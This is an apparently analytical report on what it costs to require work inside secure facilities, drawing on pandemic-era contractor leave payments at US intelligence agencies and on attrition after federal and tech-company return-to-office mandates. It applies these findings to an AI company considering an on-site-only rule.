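Sorting tasks helps much less when the site closes than in an ordinary week, because the protected work stops while the people who do it still need their pay. When US intelligence agencies faced this problem with their contractors' employees in March 2020, they paid for many to stay at home rather than leave the contractors to lay them off. The records of those payments are the closest thing to a price for closing a secure site.

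### Who qualified and what agencies paid

Section 3610 of the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 27, 2020, let federal agencies reimburse contractors for paid leave they gave employees. An employee qualified only if pandemic closures or restrictions kept them away from a government-approved worksite, which could be the contractor's own building, and they could not do their job remotely.

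Under ODNI's *IC Guiding Principles for the IC Acquisition & Procurement Community* (2020), intelligence agencies were to pay the lowest billing rate that applied under the contract, for an average of no more than 40 hours a week per employee, and to subtract any pandemic relief credits available to the contractor. Agencies at first differed over whether the rate could include profit, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2020). In July 2020 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which coordinates contracting policy across the government, told agencies that they should generally leave profit out.

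Suppose an engineer's lowest applicable billing rate is $100 an hour, of which $7 is profit. For a 40-hour week at home, the agency would pay the contractor 40 × $93, or $3,720. If the contractor could claim a $500 credit for that week, the payment would fall to $3,220. A billing rate normally covers benefits and overheads as well as wages, so an idle week costs the agency more than the engineer's pay.

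In return, the agency got a worker in a "ready state", paid at home and able to come back at short notice. At the NSA, that meant within two hours, so workers could not spend the closure with family in another state. ODNI wanted agencies to put as many contractor staff as possible in a ready state, both to slow the spread of the virus and to keep skilled people, many of them cleared, from leaving.

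Congress provided no new money for Section 3610 reimbursements. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Department of Defense Implementation of Section 3610* (2020) explains that agencies could use any funds legally available to them. An agency that reimbursed a contractor for idle time therefore usually had to take the money from something else. Agencies could also refuse to pay. Congress extended the authority three times, the last time to September 30, 2021.

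### What four agencies recorded

GAO's follow-up report, *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021), found that four agencies' use of Section 3610 totaled at least $882.8 million from January 31, 2020 to March 31, 2021, though the agencies did not all count the same thing.

| Agency | Amount | What the amount counts |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $760.7 million | Leave costs that contractors incurred, subject to audit |
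| Defense | $73.2 million | Money committed through contracts, after corrections |
| NASA | At least $47.5 million | The part of $80 million in pandemic costs that officials attributed to Section 3610 |
| Homeland Security | $1.4 million | Money committed through contracts |

Energy's figure is ten times Defense's, although Defense spends far more on contractors. Energy used money already in its contracts to retain specialists at its national laboratories and nuclear cleanup sites, and processed the claims through its ordinary invoicing. Defense officials said they could not pay the full bill from existing funds without harming modernization or readiness. Several large contractors told GAO that they would not assemble the paperwork Defense required until they saw a clearer sign of funding. The amounts therefore reflect each agency's willingness to pay as much as they reflect how much time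 people lost.

The Defense Department's estimate of what its contractors could have claimed is closer to the real cost. In December 2020 the department told Congress that contractors had incurred $4.25 billion in leave costs potentially eligible for reimbursement, or 1.5 percent of its contract obligations over the same period. It later put the total through September 2021 at $7 billion. Both figures are rough. For the first, the department extrapolated from the largest contractors' estimates to the rest of the industry. Both also include leave for people who build and test aircraft and ships, so neither isolates staff who needed a SCIF.

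The government had also classed defense contractors as critical infrastructure, so it expected them to keep normal schedules where they safely could. The cost would have been higher if it had ordered them to close.

Costs appear to have been highest at the start. Energy had reimbursed almost $550 million when GAO reported in September 2020, more than 70 percent of the total it recorded by March 2021. Defense's estimates show a similar decline. If both estimates start in late March 2020, they imply about $500 million a month until mid-December and a little under $300 million a month after that. By then, contractors had bought protective equipment, spread people across shifts and found other work for them. Of the 15 contractors that GAO interviewed, 11 had moved employees to different contracts or projects. One contractor was claiming reimbursement for only three people.

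Homeland Security held down its Section 3610 costs by keeping buildings open and changing the work contractors did there. For example, its offices needed less frequent cleaning once staff were teleworking, so it had the cleaners do more thorough work instead of sending them home.

### The NSA's larger bill

Contractors invoiced the NSA for $917 million under Section 3610, according to an audit by the agency's inspector general. That is more than 12 times what the Defense Department reported, even though the NSA is part of the department, and more than the total for all four agencies.

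The explanation is that both GAO reports left out the intelligence agencies, and the 2020 report names the NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) among them. Defense's $73.2 million therefore does not cover the NSA's contractors. The two sums also measure different things, since an invoice is a request for payment and Defense counted money it had committed. The $882.8 million figure is not the government's whole bill, because it leaves out the contractors whose working conditions most resemble an on-site-only rule.

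The NSA did not let contractors telework from private homes, so contractor employees it sent home could not do even unclassified contract work there. Some of the $917 million paid for idle hours that this policy caused. An agency with unclassified systems ready for contractors would have paid for fewer of them.

The number of hours that the $917 million paid for is uncertain. A correction raised the count from 81,000 to 6.4 million, but the larger number remained unverified. The original count implies an implausible rate of more than $11,000 an hour. The corrected count would give a believable rate, but the auditors warned against deriving one at all. If 6.4 million is right, it equals about 3,100 people staying at home for a full year of 40-hour weeks, though this comparison is useful only as an indication of scale.

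The auditors also questioned $16.4 million in a sample of 25 invoices. Auditors question a cost when it seems to break the rules or lacks supporting documents, so some of this money may have been properly due. If they chose large or unusual invoices, as auditors often do, the sample is a poor guide to the error rate in the rest. The DIA Office of the Inspector General's *DIA OIG Semiannual Report to Congress, October 1, 2020-March 31, 2021* (2021) also lists questioned costs at the Defense Intelligence Agency, though a smaller amount, $1.5 million. GAO reported that contracting officers elsewhere in the Defense Department had to rely on contractors' assurances that nobody else was paying them for the same leave.

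### Half the staff at a time

The NRO stayed open with fewer people on site. From March 16, 2020, it divided most of its staff into two teams, blue and gold, which came in on alternating weeks. The NRO Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the National Reconnaissance Office's COVID-19 Pandemic Response* (2020) found that the agency met all its obligations to collect and deliver intelligence. NRO staff knew of no case in which the virus had spread at work.

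An official quoted in the inspector general's later evaluation of Section 3610, from January 2021, estimated that the government got about 50 cents back for each dollar it spent. This is one person's judgment, but it is consistent with an alternating-week schedule, in which someone who can do nothing useful at home produces half as much for the same pay. The estimate leaves out the value of keeping healthy, trained people available for their next week on site, which was the purpose of the payments.

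Actual output could be higher or lower than half. Many contractor employees on the alternating schedule said their managers encouraged or forced them to work 80 hours in their week on site. This kept their billable hours at an average of 40 a week and avoided a claim for leave, but few people are as productive in the 75th hour as in the 30th. Other contractors came in to find no government staff to direct them. "We were at work but had nothing to do," one told the NRO Office of Inspector General. Splitting a team in two can also reduce its output by more than half if people who depend on each other end up in different halves.

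Work at home did not fill the gap either. The director called for unclassified projects, but the agency told contractors that it would not modify their contracts to let them do unclassified work from home. Government staff without agency-issued equipment could generally do only training or professional development. About 70 percent of respondents to the inspector general's survey that summer were contractors, so the restriction affected much of the workforce.

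Daily operations suffered less than future projects. The director was satisfied with current missions but worried about "missions or capabilities that will be delivered 12 months out". ODNI had likewise offered to support agencies that let development deadlines slip. AI research is mostly work on future projects, so a company could keep its released products running through a closure and discover the damage only when its next model was late.

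Contractors with their own SCIFs could also spread staff across shifts. *Negotiating Secure Work During the Pandemic* (2020), a report from AFCEA, an association for defense and intelligence technology, describes how Hexagon Federal ran three shifts in its facilities. Unlike alternating weeks, three shifts can give everyone a full working week with a third of the people in the room at once, but some people have to work at night. Hexagon's chief operating officer also wanted agencies to recognize each other's approval of company SCIFs more readily, so that staff could use whichever room had space.

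### Whether the payments kept people

Twelve of the 15 contractors told GAO that reimbursement had a great or moderate effect on their ability to retain employees. Some specifically mentioned employees with clearances or years of specialized training. The contractors were not a representative sample. GAO chose them from companies that had received or requested the money, and they ranged from Boeing to the Melwood Horticultural Training Center. They stood to benefit if the program continued, and GAO did not compare their employee departures with those at similar companies that were not reimbursed.

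"Retain" can also mean either not laying workers off or keeping them from quitting. The contractors said the money let them avoid some furloughs and layoffs, so part of the effect was of the first kind. An AI company with plenty of cash would be unlikely to lay off its researchers over a closure of a few weeks. It would want to know how many would quit while on full pay, which cannot be determined from the interviews.

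The January 2021 NRO evaluation helps explain why contractors feared losing people. It put the time to clear a contractor employee at 355 days and the cost at $4,725. The cost is minor, about the same as six days' leave for the engineer in the earlier example. The delay matters far more, because a new hire may be unable to do the classified part of the job for most of a year.

Whether the payments were worth making depends on how many departures they prevented, as well as on the delay. Suppose an agency pays for 100 such engineers to stay at home for eight weeks, at a cost of about $3 million. If 20 of them would otherwise have left for good, it has paid roughly $150,000 for each departure it prevented. If only five would have left, it has paid about $600,000 for each. The agency doesn't pay the billing rate while a post is empty, so it loses only the value of the work beyond that rate, plus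 the cost of training a replacement. A contractor may avoid the wait by hiring someone who already has a clearance, though this often moves the vacancy to another program.

The same evaluation reported that some staff left despite being paid, moving to employers with more flexible arrangements. This problem also arises in defense and intelligence work outside a pandemic. People in a ready state receive a salary but cannot make progress on their work, and they have to stay within reach of the building, while a competing job they can do from home would let them both earn a salary and work.

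### When a company closes its own site

An AI company could not pass most of this cost to the government, because Section 3610 covered work under federal contracts and the authority has lapsed. The agencies also have not left a common set of instructions for the next emergency. GAO recommended in 2021 that OMB collect and share the lessons, and still listed the recommendation as open in its last update, from March 2025.

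The company would pay its researchers during an epidemic with or without an on-site-only rule, but without the rule they would keep working from home. The added loss from the rule is therefore the work they cannot do. Their pay is a rough minimum for the value of that work, since a company seldom employs people whose work is worth less than they cost. Adding their salaries to the value of the lost work would count the same loss twice. Idle computing power is a separate loss.

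Keeping the site partly open can prevent much of the loss from a full closure. Suppose a restriction lasts ten weeks at a company where a fifth of each researcher's work needs no protection. If the site closes completely, each researcher can do two weeks' worth of work at home and loses eight. If researchers alternate weeks on site and save their unprotected work for home, each does five weeks of protected work and two of unprotected work, and loses three. The NRO's experience suggests that the real loss would be higher, because split teams wait for each other, and that the benefit depends on having laptops, networks and permissions ready beforehand.

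A second secure site would help after a fire or flood, but less in an epidemic that restricts access to both sites. The company would also need to decide in advance which work gets priority for the available desks. The NRO sorted its functions into four tiers only after the pandemic had begun, and offices applied them differently, so some people came in for tasks that could have waited. NASA was better prepared because its contracts already had clauses for closures, such as those caused by hurricanes. Several contractors told GAO that NASA's reimbursement process was clearer than Defense's.

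How long a departure would affect the company depends on how it vets staff. If it runs its own checks, it might replace someone in weeks or a few months. If it required government clearances and they took as long as the NRO's, the position of a researcher who quit during a two-month closure could stay empty long after the building reopened, unless the company already had candidates being cleared.

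## Departures, hiring and morale in defense and intelligence agencies

Slow vetting harms an employer most when many people leave. No intelligence agency has published how many of its staff left because they could not work from home, so the evidence consists of attrition rates from before the pandemic, officials' accounts of losing people to more flexible employers, and federal records from 2025, when an order to return to the office coincided with mass buyouts.

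### NSA attrition before the pandemic

In January 2018, NSA officials put annual attrition at 5.6 percent among staff in science, technology and math, according to The Virginia Gazette's *NSA is losing talent over low pay, flagging morale and reorganization*, a reprinted Washington Post story. The rate was 8 or 9 percent among hackers and among staff at the 24-hour center that monitors for cyberattacks. Defense One (2023) gave 8 percent as the NSA's general rate, but the 2018 story reports it only for those two groups.

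These figures are old, but they describe people who already worked under an on-site-only rule, and they were low by the standards of the civilian technology industry. An organization can evidently run under such a rule for years without heavy turnover. However, few competing employers let engineers work from home in 2018, and more staff could leave under the same rule today because they have better alternatives.

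The former employees in the 2018 story complained about pay, promotion by seniority and a disruptive reorganization. They did not mention working from home. Some blamed security measures introduced after a series of leaks, which limited their access to data and made their work harder. The NSA's director at the time, Michael Rogers, warned that driving away the most valuable people for the sake of security would be "a self-induced mission kill".

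Individual teams can also lose many people even when average attrition is low. One former official said some NSA groups had lost almost half their staff, and a former employee said people "tend to quit in packs". Losing five people from a ten-person research team could do more damage than losing five from across a company.

ClearanceJobs (2024) reported that the NSA's retention efforts had lowered attrition by "more than a percent" by October 2024. The drop is substantial if that means a percentage point, but trivial if it means 1 percent of the earlier rate. Telework was still rare at the agency, so it probably explains little of the improvement.

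NSA leaders expected flexibility to help with hiring. More than half of the workforce was eligible to retire, Federal News Network reported, so the agency had to hire heavily. The outlet's *Amid historic hiring surge, NSA considers hybrid, unclassified work options* (2023) quotes the director, Paul Nakasone, questioning whether all of the agency's work had to be done in a SCIF. The NSA now advertises hybrid work to applicants.

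### Losing people to more flexible employers

Officials from only one to three of the 19 Defense Department components that GAO interviewed said telework had hurt the morale and retention of ineligible colleagues, such as staff on classified work. Officials from 10 to 13 components said they had lost people to organizations offering more telework or remote work. GAO presents these losses as a result of the morale problem, but most of the components reporting losses had not mentioned that problem. Some of the people who left may have been teleworkers who wanted more days at home.

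GAO's counts could be too low, because it recorded what officials raised themselves instead of asking everyone the same questions. On the other hand, it chose many of the components for their heavy telework use, and ineligible staff there had the most reason to feel left out. Most of the officials worked in human resources, and GAO interviewed them before the 2025 return order had taken full effect. Only one of the 19 components, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, was an intelligence agency, and the personnel database GAO analyzed leaves out civilians in the intelligence agencies.

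One official told GAO that attrition rose in hard-to-fill jobs such as information technology when staff began returning to worksites after the pandemic. An AI company that required on-site work would be making a similar change, because its staff are used to working from home some days. But the official gave no figure, and many other employers also had high turnover in those years.

Karen Mumford, who headed contracting at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the agency was also losing officers to government agencies that offered full-time telework, according to GovCon Wire's *IC Agencies Pushing Telework Expansion to Address Workforce Attrition*. If she meant contracting staff, they were unusually easy to lure away because they could do much the same job from home for another agency. Contracting accounted for 11 percent of the Defense Department's telework hours in the three 2024 pay periods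 that GAO examined, more than any other occupation. An analyst of intercepted communications would have trouble finding a similar job that allowed full-time telework.

AI researchers' position is more like the contracting officer's, because several companies want the same skills and some let employees work from home some days. If only one developer adopted an on-site-only rule, its researchers could move to a rival without changing their line of work. Each company would probably lose fewer people if all the leading developers had to follow the rule.

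Contractors have to replace cleared staff too. Mumford said clearing a contractor's employees could take three to five months, which made it hard to hold companies to their performance targets. A post that stays empty that long loses 25 to 42 percent of a year's work. The NRO's figure of 355 days is much longer, perhaps because the two agencies counted different stages of the process or different kinds of applicant. The NRO's contractors had also lost people to more flexible employers. Mark DeVido, who ran the NRO's contracts office, said the office was examining new contracts case by case for work that people could do outside a SCIF.

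An official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense told GAO that when more civilians worked from home, the department might have to pay contractors more for on-site tasks such as managing access to classified spaces. An on-site-only rule would avoid that cost, but it is probably small compared with the cost of replacing staff who leave.

### What applications and surveys can show

One Defense component advertised a hard-to-fill job locally and received 30 applications, all from unqualified people. It then advertised the job as remote and received 1,000 applications. GAO does not report how many of those came from qualified people.

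The same pattern appears across the government, though it is less extreme. GAO's *Federal Remote Work* (2025) cites an analysis by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, which found that remote job announcements drew an average of 366 applications, compared with 51 for similar non-remote jobs. Agencies that advertised a larger share of their jobs as remote were also more likely to meet hiring goals for critical occupations. But agencies chose which jobs to advertise as remote, and only about 3 percent of announcements from 2022 to 2024 were for remote jobs.

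The sevenfold difference would greatly overstate the effect of an on-site-only rule on a company like OpenAI. A remote job is open to people across the country, while OpenAI's research jobs already require three days a week in the office. Most applicants for those jobs must be willing to live nearby, so the rule would make the jobs less attractive to them but wouldn't exclude them. The federal comparison is more relevant to a company that hires people who seldom come in.

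The Social Security Administration's experience shows how far people's stated plans can differ from what they do. In a 2024 survey, about 37 percent of the agency's respondents said they planned to leave within a year, according to GAO's *Federal Telework* (2026). Almost half of those, or close to 18 percent of all respondents, said telework or remote work options had influenced their plans. Officials believed these employees were looking for more telework elsewhere.

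The agency then cut telework from 35 percent of hours in the first three months of 2025 to 13 percent in April and May. Government Executive wrote in a headline that effectively ending telework had increased attrition, but GAO had found only a risk of losing staff, based on a survey taken before the cut.

The agency lost employees equal to 15.1 percent of its average workforce during 2025, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). That is less than half the share who had said they planned to leave, even though the government was paying people to resign. One reason may be that 21 percent had hoped to move to another federal job, and a hiring freeze closed many of those jobs. An AI company that asked its researchers whether they would quit over an on-site-only rule should expect more of them to say yes than would leave.

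### The 2025 return order and the buyouts

The President issued the return-to-office order on January 20, 2025. The Defense Department barred most routine telework four days later, then gave senior executives a week to return and most other staff up to four months. About 20,000 of its civilian employees had approval to work remotely from outside commuting distance. They had to move, obtain an exemption or leave. The department warned in its plan that the order could harm recruitment and retention.

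On January 28, OPM announced deferred resignation, a buyout under which employees who agreed to resign could generally stay on paid leave until September 30. Anyone who accepted was exempt from the return-to-office order. The buyout therefore suited people who objected to the order, but it equally suited people who were about to retire or feared being laid off. Because personnel records show who took the buyout but not why, an estimate of the order's effect would be too high if it counted all of these people as telework losses and too low if it counted none of them.

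In 2025, 116,089 employees left the Defense Department, or 15.8 percent of its average civilian workforce. Across the 22 large agencies that gave GAO data, 34 percent of departures were deferred resignations and 46 percent were other retirements and resignations. Layoffs made up under 2 percent, but the threat of layoffs, the dismissal of recently hired staff and weaker job protections could have persuaded many others to leave.

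Axios' *Trump's return to office order worked* (2025) reported that many employees had left because their office was too far away or was one they had never visited. It also described the order as part of an effort to push federal workers out. An AI company would want its researchers to stay and could show this by, for instance, offering a raise with the on-site rule. Its staff might then react less strongly than federal employees did to losing the same number of days at home.

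Comparing agencies does not solve the problem. The table combines GAO's figures on remote workers with its figures on departures.

| Agency | Remote workers as share of staff, June 2024 | Departures in 2025 as share of average workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 56.7% | 70.4% |
| General Services Administration | 49.6% | 47.4% |
| Housing and Urban Development | 9.2% | 43.7% |
| Defense | 4.6% | 15.8% |
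| Social Security Administration | 1.3% | 15.1% |
| Justice | 1.4% | 14.6% |

An agency's staff losses probably depended more on how hard the administration cut it than on how many of its employees had worked from home. The two agencies with the most remote workers did lose the largest shares of their staff, possibly because of the return order, but one of them, Education, was also among the three departments that carried out nearly all of the layoffs. Housing and Urban Development had few remote workers and lost 44 percent of its staff. Social Security had almost no fully remote staff, but 71 percent of its employees teleworked at least three days in a two-week period in December 2024. It lost a smaller share of its workforce than the 17.6 percent average for the 22 agencies.

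Fenizia and Makridis (2026), in *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce*, compared federal employees in a Gallup survey panel with state and local government workers, a better comparison group because the 2025 reforms did not affect them. Relative to that group, federal workers' job satisfaction fell by about 0.40 standard deviations in the second quarter of 2025. The share looking for another job rose by about 8 percentage points early in the year, but the increase soon faded. The estimates hardly changed when they controlled for whether people worked remotely, so Fenizia and Makridis concluded that return-to-office policies were unlikely to be the main cause.

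That is useful evidence about morale, but it does not establish how many people left because they lost telework. The reforms themselves changed who worked remotely, so controlling for remote work afterward cannot fully isolate the effect of losing it. The study also does not compare departures among people who lost telework with those among people who never had it. Makridis and Lloyd wrote in their summary for Gallup, *What 2025 Federal Reforms Did to Worker Engagement*, that employee experiences had "largely rebounded" by the end of 2025. In the full study, however, job satisfaction in early 2026 was still about 0.30 standard deviations below its earlier trend.

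Most of the buyouts were over by 2026 but the in-person rule remained, so departures that year provide further evidence of the rule's effect. Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, analyzed OPM's monthly records and found that about 317,000 permanent employees left in 2025, more than twice the usual number. From January to August 2026, people left at about the usual rate. This makes a large, lasting effect of the rule less likely but does not rule one out, because the people who most disliked the rule may already have left, and those who remained had fewer federal jobs to move to while hiring was still about a quarter below normal.

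### Departures from the CIA and NSA

Former officials describe an exodus from the CIA since the start of 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CIA staff exodus leaves new retirees waiting months for benefits*, published in August 2026, cites one former official's estimate that perhaps more than 1,000 people had left a workforce of about 22,000. The agency keeps the real numbers secret. A loss of 1,000 would be 4.5 percent over about a year and a half, lower than the NSA's ordinary attrition in 2018. The estimate may leave out routine departures or subtract new hires, so it is a poor basis for an attrition rate.

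In May 2025 the administration told Congress that it planned to cut the CIA by 1,200 people over several years, mostly through attrition and reduced hiring. CIA staff could also take deferred resignation. The NSA planned to cut about 2,000 civilians by the end of 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *A leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten NSA morale, operational strength*. People familiar with the NSA linked its low morale to the firing of its director, the departure of other leaders and months without a permanent replacement. A government shutdown had also put some staff on unpaid leave. In July 2026 the acting intelligence chief announced a 30 percent staff reduction at ODNI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

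The return-to-office order is an especially weak explanation for departures from the NSA, because few of its staff teleworked. If the 4 percent telework figure from 2023 refers to the share of staff, it equals about 840 of the 21,000 civilians who worked at the agency's headquarters in 2018, less than half the number of jobs the agency wanted to cut. Some NSA staff may have left because they had never been allowed to work from home, but that restriction predates 2025.

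The order may even have helped these agencies keep people. The Defense Intelligence Agency had been losing officers to agencies with full-time telework, and in 2025 most of those agencies stopped offering it. A drop in departures to those agencies would be evidence that telework had been drawing officers away, although the hiring freeze would also have reduced those departures.

### Data that could isolate the effect

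A convincing study would compare people in the same agency and occupation, of similar age and length of service, who lost different numbers of days of telework under the order. If, for example, the annual resignation rate rose from 6 to 10 percent among engineers who lost two days of telework a week, and from 5 to 8 percent among engineers who had always worked on site, the extra rise of 1 percentage point would be an estimate of the effect of losing telework, because the buyouts and general turmoil would have affected both groups.

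Even that comparison could be misleading. Engineers who had always worked on site might have felt better once their colleagues had to come in too, which would make the effect of losing telework look larger than it was. The comparison is also valid only if the buyout was equally attractive to both groups. A study of resignations in 2023 and 2024 would avoid the buyout problem, but it would need differences in telework that did not simply reflect which jobs people had chosen.

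The Defense Department has some of the necessary records. Its data on which positions were eligible for telework were generally complete, but in February 2025, 15 percent of records did not show whether the individual employee was eligible. OPM now publishes monthly workforce data, including departures. A researcher would still need to know how many days each person had worked at home and where those who left went next. Intelligence agencies would probably have to do the analysis for their own staff.

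No published study appears to have made this comparison. *Mandated Return-to-Office Policies and Federal Employee Well-Being* (2026) uses qualitative data from three surveys of federal workers conducted in 2024 and 2025. It found that the return order disrupted routines, reduced people's sense of control and added emotional and practical strain. These are plausible reasons to quit, but the findings do not include a departure rate. IFPTE, a union for professional and technical workers, publicized the *2026 Federal Employee Exit Survey* (2026), which asks why people left federal service. Its respondents are volunteers, so people with strong grievances may be overrepresented.

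The Air Force may already have better evidence. In 2023 and 2024, it asked civilians who were resigning or retiring how much each of 72 factors influenced their decision. GAO lists the survey among the department's informal evaluations of telework but did not report the results because it had not assessed the survey's methods. The answers predate the buyouts, so they could show how telework ranked against pay, management and other reasons for leaving.

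## Departures after return-to-office mandates at technology firms

Departure data are better for technology companies than for intelligence agencies because many technology employees post their job histories online. Economists can see when someone left, where they went and whether the new job was more senior. The companies' return-to-office mandates were milder than an on-site-only rule, but some eliminated just as many days of working from home.

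### Microsoft, Apple and SpaceX

Van Dijcke, Gunsilius and Wright (2024), in *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution*, used résumé data to estimate how mandates in 2022 changed the workforce at Microsoft, Apple and SpaceX. They chose these companies from a longer list of technology companies with mandates, keeping only those with no layoffs in the two quarters before the mandate or the quarter after it. Office attendance had been optional at all three. From April 2022, Microsoft required attendance about half the time and Apple one day a week. SpaceX required 40 hours a week in the office, with immediate effect.

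A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because technology companies were hiring quickly that spring and took on many new graduates in June. Van Dijcke and colleagues therefore built a "synthetic" Microsoft, a weighted average of 31 companies that had no mandate at the time. They chose weights that reproduced Microsoft's mix of job titles before April, then used the same weights to predict its mix afterward. If F(y) is the share of a company's staff who hold title y or a more junior one, the estimated effect is:

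effect(y) = F(y) at Microsoft − [w₁F₁(y) + w₂F₂(y) + … + w₃₁F₃₁(y)]

The weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. In an invented example with two comparison companies, suppose 46 percent of Microsoft's staff are below senior rank before the mandate. The share is 50 percent at company A and 40 percent at company B, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce Microsoft's 46 percent. If the two companies' shares rise to 51 and 41 percent after the mandate, the predicted share for Microsoft without the mandate is 47 percent. An actual share of 48.7 percent would put the effect of the mandate at 1.7 percentage points.

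Van Dijcke and colleagues tested whether chance could produce such a gap by repeating the calculation for each comparison company as if it had issued a mandate. The p-value is the share of all the companies whose result stands out at least as much as the studied company's. Microsoft's change in titles stood out more than that of any of the other 31 companies, which gives a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03.

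They revised the paper in 2026, and the estimates are now about half as large or smaller.

| Company | Attendance required | Shift toward junior titles, 2024 version | Shift toward junior titles, 2026 version | p-value, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 day a week | Under 4% | Up to 2% | 0.07 |
| Microsoft | About half the time | Over 4% | About 1.7% | 0.03 |
| SpaceX | Full time | Up to 15% | Up to 5% | 0.046 |

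An older figure comes from a news article, *Some of the most talented, high-ranking workers at Apple, Microsoft, and SpaceX* (Thier, 2024), which reported that the "top-brass" share of staff at SpaceX had fallen by 15 percent. That is three times the current best estimate. "Top brass" is also the wrong description, because at least half the staff at these companies hold titles classed as senior or higher in the data. The group therefore includes many experienced engineers as well as executives.

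The percentages also do not measure the share of senior people who quit. Microsoft's result means a company of 1,000 would have about 17 fewer senior people than without the mandate. If 500 of the 1,000 were senior, that would be 3.4 percent of the senior staff.

SpaceX required full-time attendance, which makes it the closest match to an on-site-only rule, and it had the largest shift. This suggests that companies lose more senior staff when they take away more home days, but three companies are too few to establish that. Apple and Microsoft had similar shifts despite very different requirements, and SpaceX differs from both in many ways besides attendance. The estimates also cover only the first quarter after each mandate, so they miss anyone who took longer to find a new job.

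### Who left Microsoft and where they went

Van Dijcke and colleagues could not detect an effect of the return-to-office mandate on the number of people who left Microsoft. The monthly departure rate was 1.55 percent before the mandate and 1.59 percent after it, while the average at the comparison companies went from 2.01 to 2.07 percent. This is weak evidence that total departures stayed the same, because the method could rule out only changes larger than about 1.5 percentage points a month, and a rise of that size would have nearly doubled departures.

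Employees who left Microsoft after the mandate were more experienced. Their average tenure rose by 111 days relative to Microsoft's synthetic control (p = 0.03). The share with senior titles rose by 8.4 percentage points, though this result is less certain (p = 0.10). Van Dijcke and colleagues think junior employees became less likely to leave, which offset the extra senior departures.

New graduates may explain part of the shift in titles. In June 2022, 62.6 percent of Microsoft's new hires were entry-level, compared with 46.4 percent at the synthetic company. Van Dijcke and colleagues found that this gap could be due to chance. But if Microsoft hired at its average rate for the period, 2.55 percent of staff a month, the extra junior hires would equal about 0.4 percent of the workforce, or almost a quarter of the 1.7-point shift.

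After the mandates, the share of leavers who joined established companies, those with at least 50 people, rose by about 5 percentage points. Meta, Snap and Intel hired people who had spent longer at Microsoft. In 2024 Van Dijcke and colleagues described the destinations as direct competitors, but in 2026 they wrote only that some were. They found no increase in the share of leavers who became unemployed, accepted a lower title or changed roles. The leavers seem to have had good alternatives, though the data do not show whether they took less pay. Van Dijcke suggested to Time that senior people cared more about remote work and had attractive offers from companies with looser rules.

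### Fifty-four technology and finance firms

*Return-to-Office Mandates and the Hidden Cost of Brain Drain* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines mandates that 54 large US technology and financial companies issued between 2020 and 2023. The researchers tracked more than three million LinkedIn profiles and compared each company's turnover with the rate in its industry. Turnover rose by 13 to 14 percent after a mandate. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with false mandate dates.

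For a company of 1,000 with 10 percent annual attrition, a 14 percent rise means 114 departures a year instead of 100. Hybrid work cut resignations by a third in a trial at the travel company Trip.com, according to The Star's *Major study from Stanford workplace guru* (2024). Reversing that effect at the 1,000-person company would mean 50 extra departures a year.

The 14 percent rise is consistent with the lack of a detectable change at Microsoft, because a 14 percent rise in Microsoft's monthly departure rate would be about 0.2 percentage points, far too small for Van Dijcke and colleagues to detect.

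Departures rose more among middle and top managers than among junior staff, and more among people who listed more skills on LinkedIn. The increase for women was nearly three times that for men. If women made up 30 percent of the staff and normally left at the same rate as men, an overall rise of 14 percent would mean about 9 percent more departures among men and 26 percent more among women. Both teams found a difference by seniority, but Van Dijcke and colleagues found no difference between men and women at Microsoft, so the evidence on gender is weaker.

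Ding and colleagues also found that vacancies took longer to fill after a mandate, an average of 63 days, up 23 percent from 51. At the company of 1,000, 100 vacancies of 51 days each would leave posts empty for a total of 5,100 days a year, while 114 vacancies of 63 days each would leave them empty for 7,182. The increase is 2,082 days, or nearly six person-years. More than half of it comes from the slower filling of the original 100 posts rather than from the extra departures.

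Ding and colleagues found that hiring rates fell by 17 percent after the mandates, even after adjusting for national trends. A company that usually lost and hired 100 people a year would now lose 114 and hire 83, shrinking by 31. Part of that shortfall could be deliberate if companies that issued mandates also wanted fewer staff.

The share of leavers whose next job was at the same or a lower rank rose from 41.6 to 46.4 percent. Ding and colleagues conclude that people gave up advancement for flexibility. A weaker job market could also have caused the rise. Van Dijcke and colleagues found no rise in demotions at Microsoft, where the mandate came while jobs were plentiful.

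### Motives, layoffs and enforcement

Some companies may have issued mandates partly to get people to leave. The Stanford economist Nick Bloom has suggested that a five-day requirement lets a company cut staff without paying severance, according to Moneywise. The TianPan.co forum post *76% of Workers Would Quit Over RTO* cites a survey in which a quarter of senior executives admitted hoping for such departures. A company that wants to shrink may also hold down raises or decline to match outside offers, and a study would then attribute some of the resulting departures to the mandate. The study's estimate of the mandate's effect would be too high for an employer that wanted people to stay.

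Van Dijcke and colleagues doubt that companies planned the losses, because it was hard to predict how staff would respond and many companies backed down when employees objected. They also applied their method to Microsoft's January 2023 layoffs of about 10,000 people and found no clear change in the mix of job titles (p = 0.10). Ordinary layoffs therefore seem unlikely to cause the loss of senior staff they found after the mandate.

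Layoffs are a bigger problem for the 14 percent estimate. A LinkedIn profile shows when a job ended but usually not why, and Ding and colleagues' study period runs into 2023. Technology companies laid off about 167,000 people in the first quarter of that year. Comparing a company with the rest of its industry removes the general trend, but not the effect of layoffs that the company ordered around the time of its mandate. Such layoffs would also help explain the fall in hiring, though they would not obviously make the remaining vacancies slower to fill.

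Weak enforcement would make the estimates too low. HRD reports that Bloom's surveys show Americans working about 25 percent of their days at home, a share that has barely changed since spring 2023 despite repeated return-to-office announcements. Bloom attributes this partly to middle managers. Employees who can quietly ignore a mandate have less reason to resign over it, and an on-site-only rule would be much harder to ignore.

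Microsoft disputes that it had a mandate. A vice president told Thier that Microsoft was a flexible, hybrid workplace and that its internal data did not match the findings. Apple said the research drew "inaccurate conclusions" about its attrition. The companies' own records would be more complete than résumés, which people may update late or never, but neither company gave figures in its response.

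### Amazon, Google and a weaker job market

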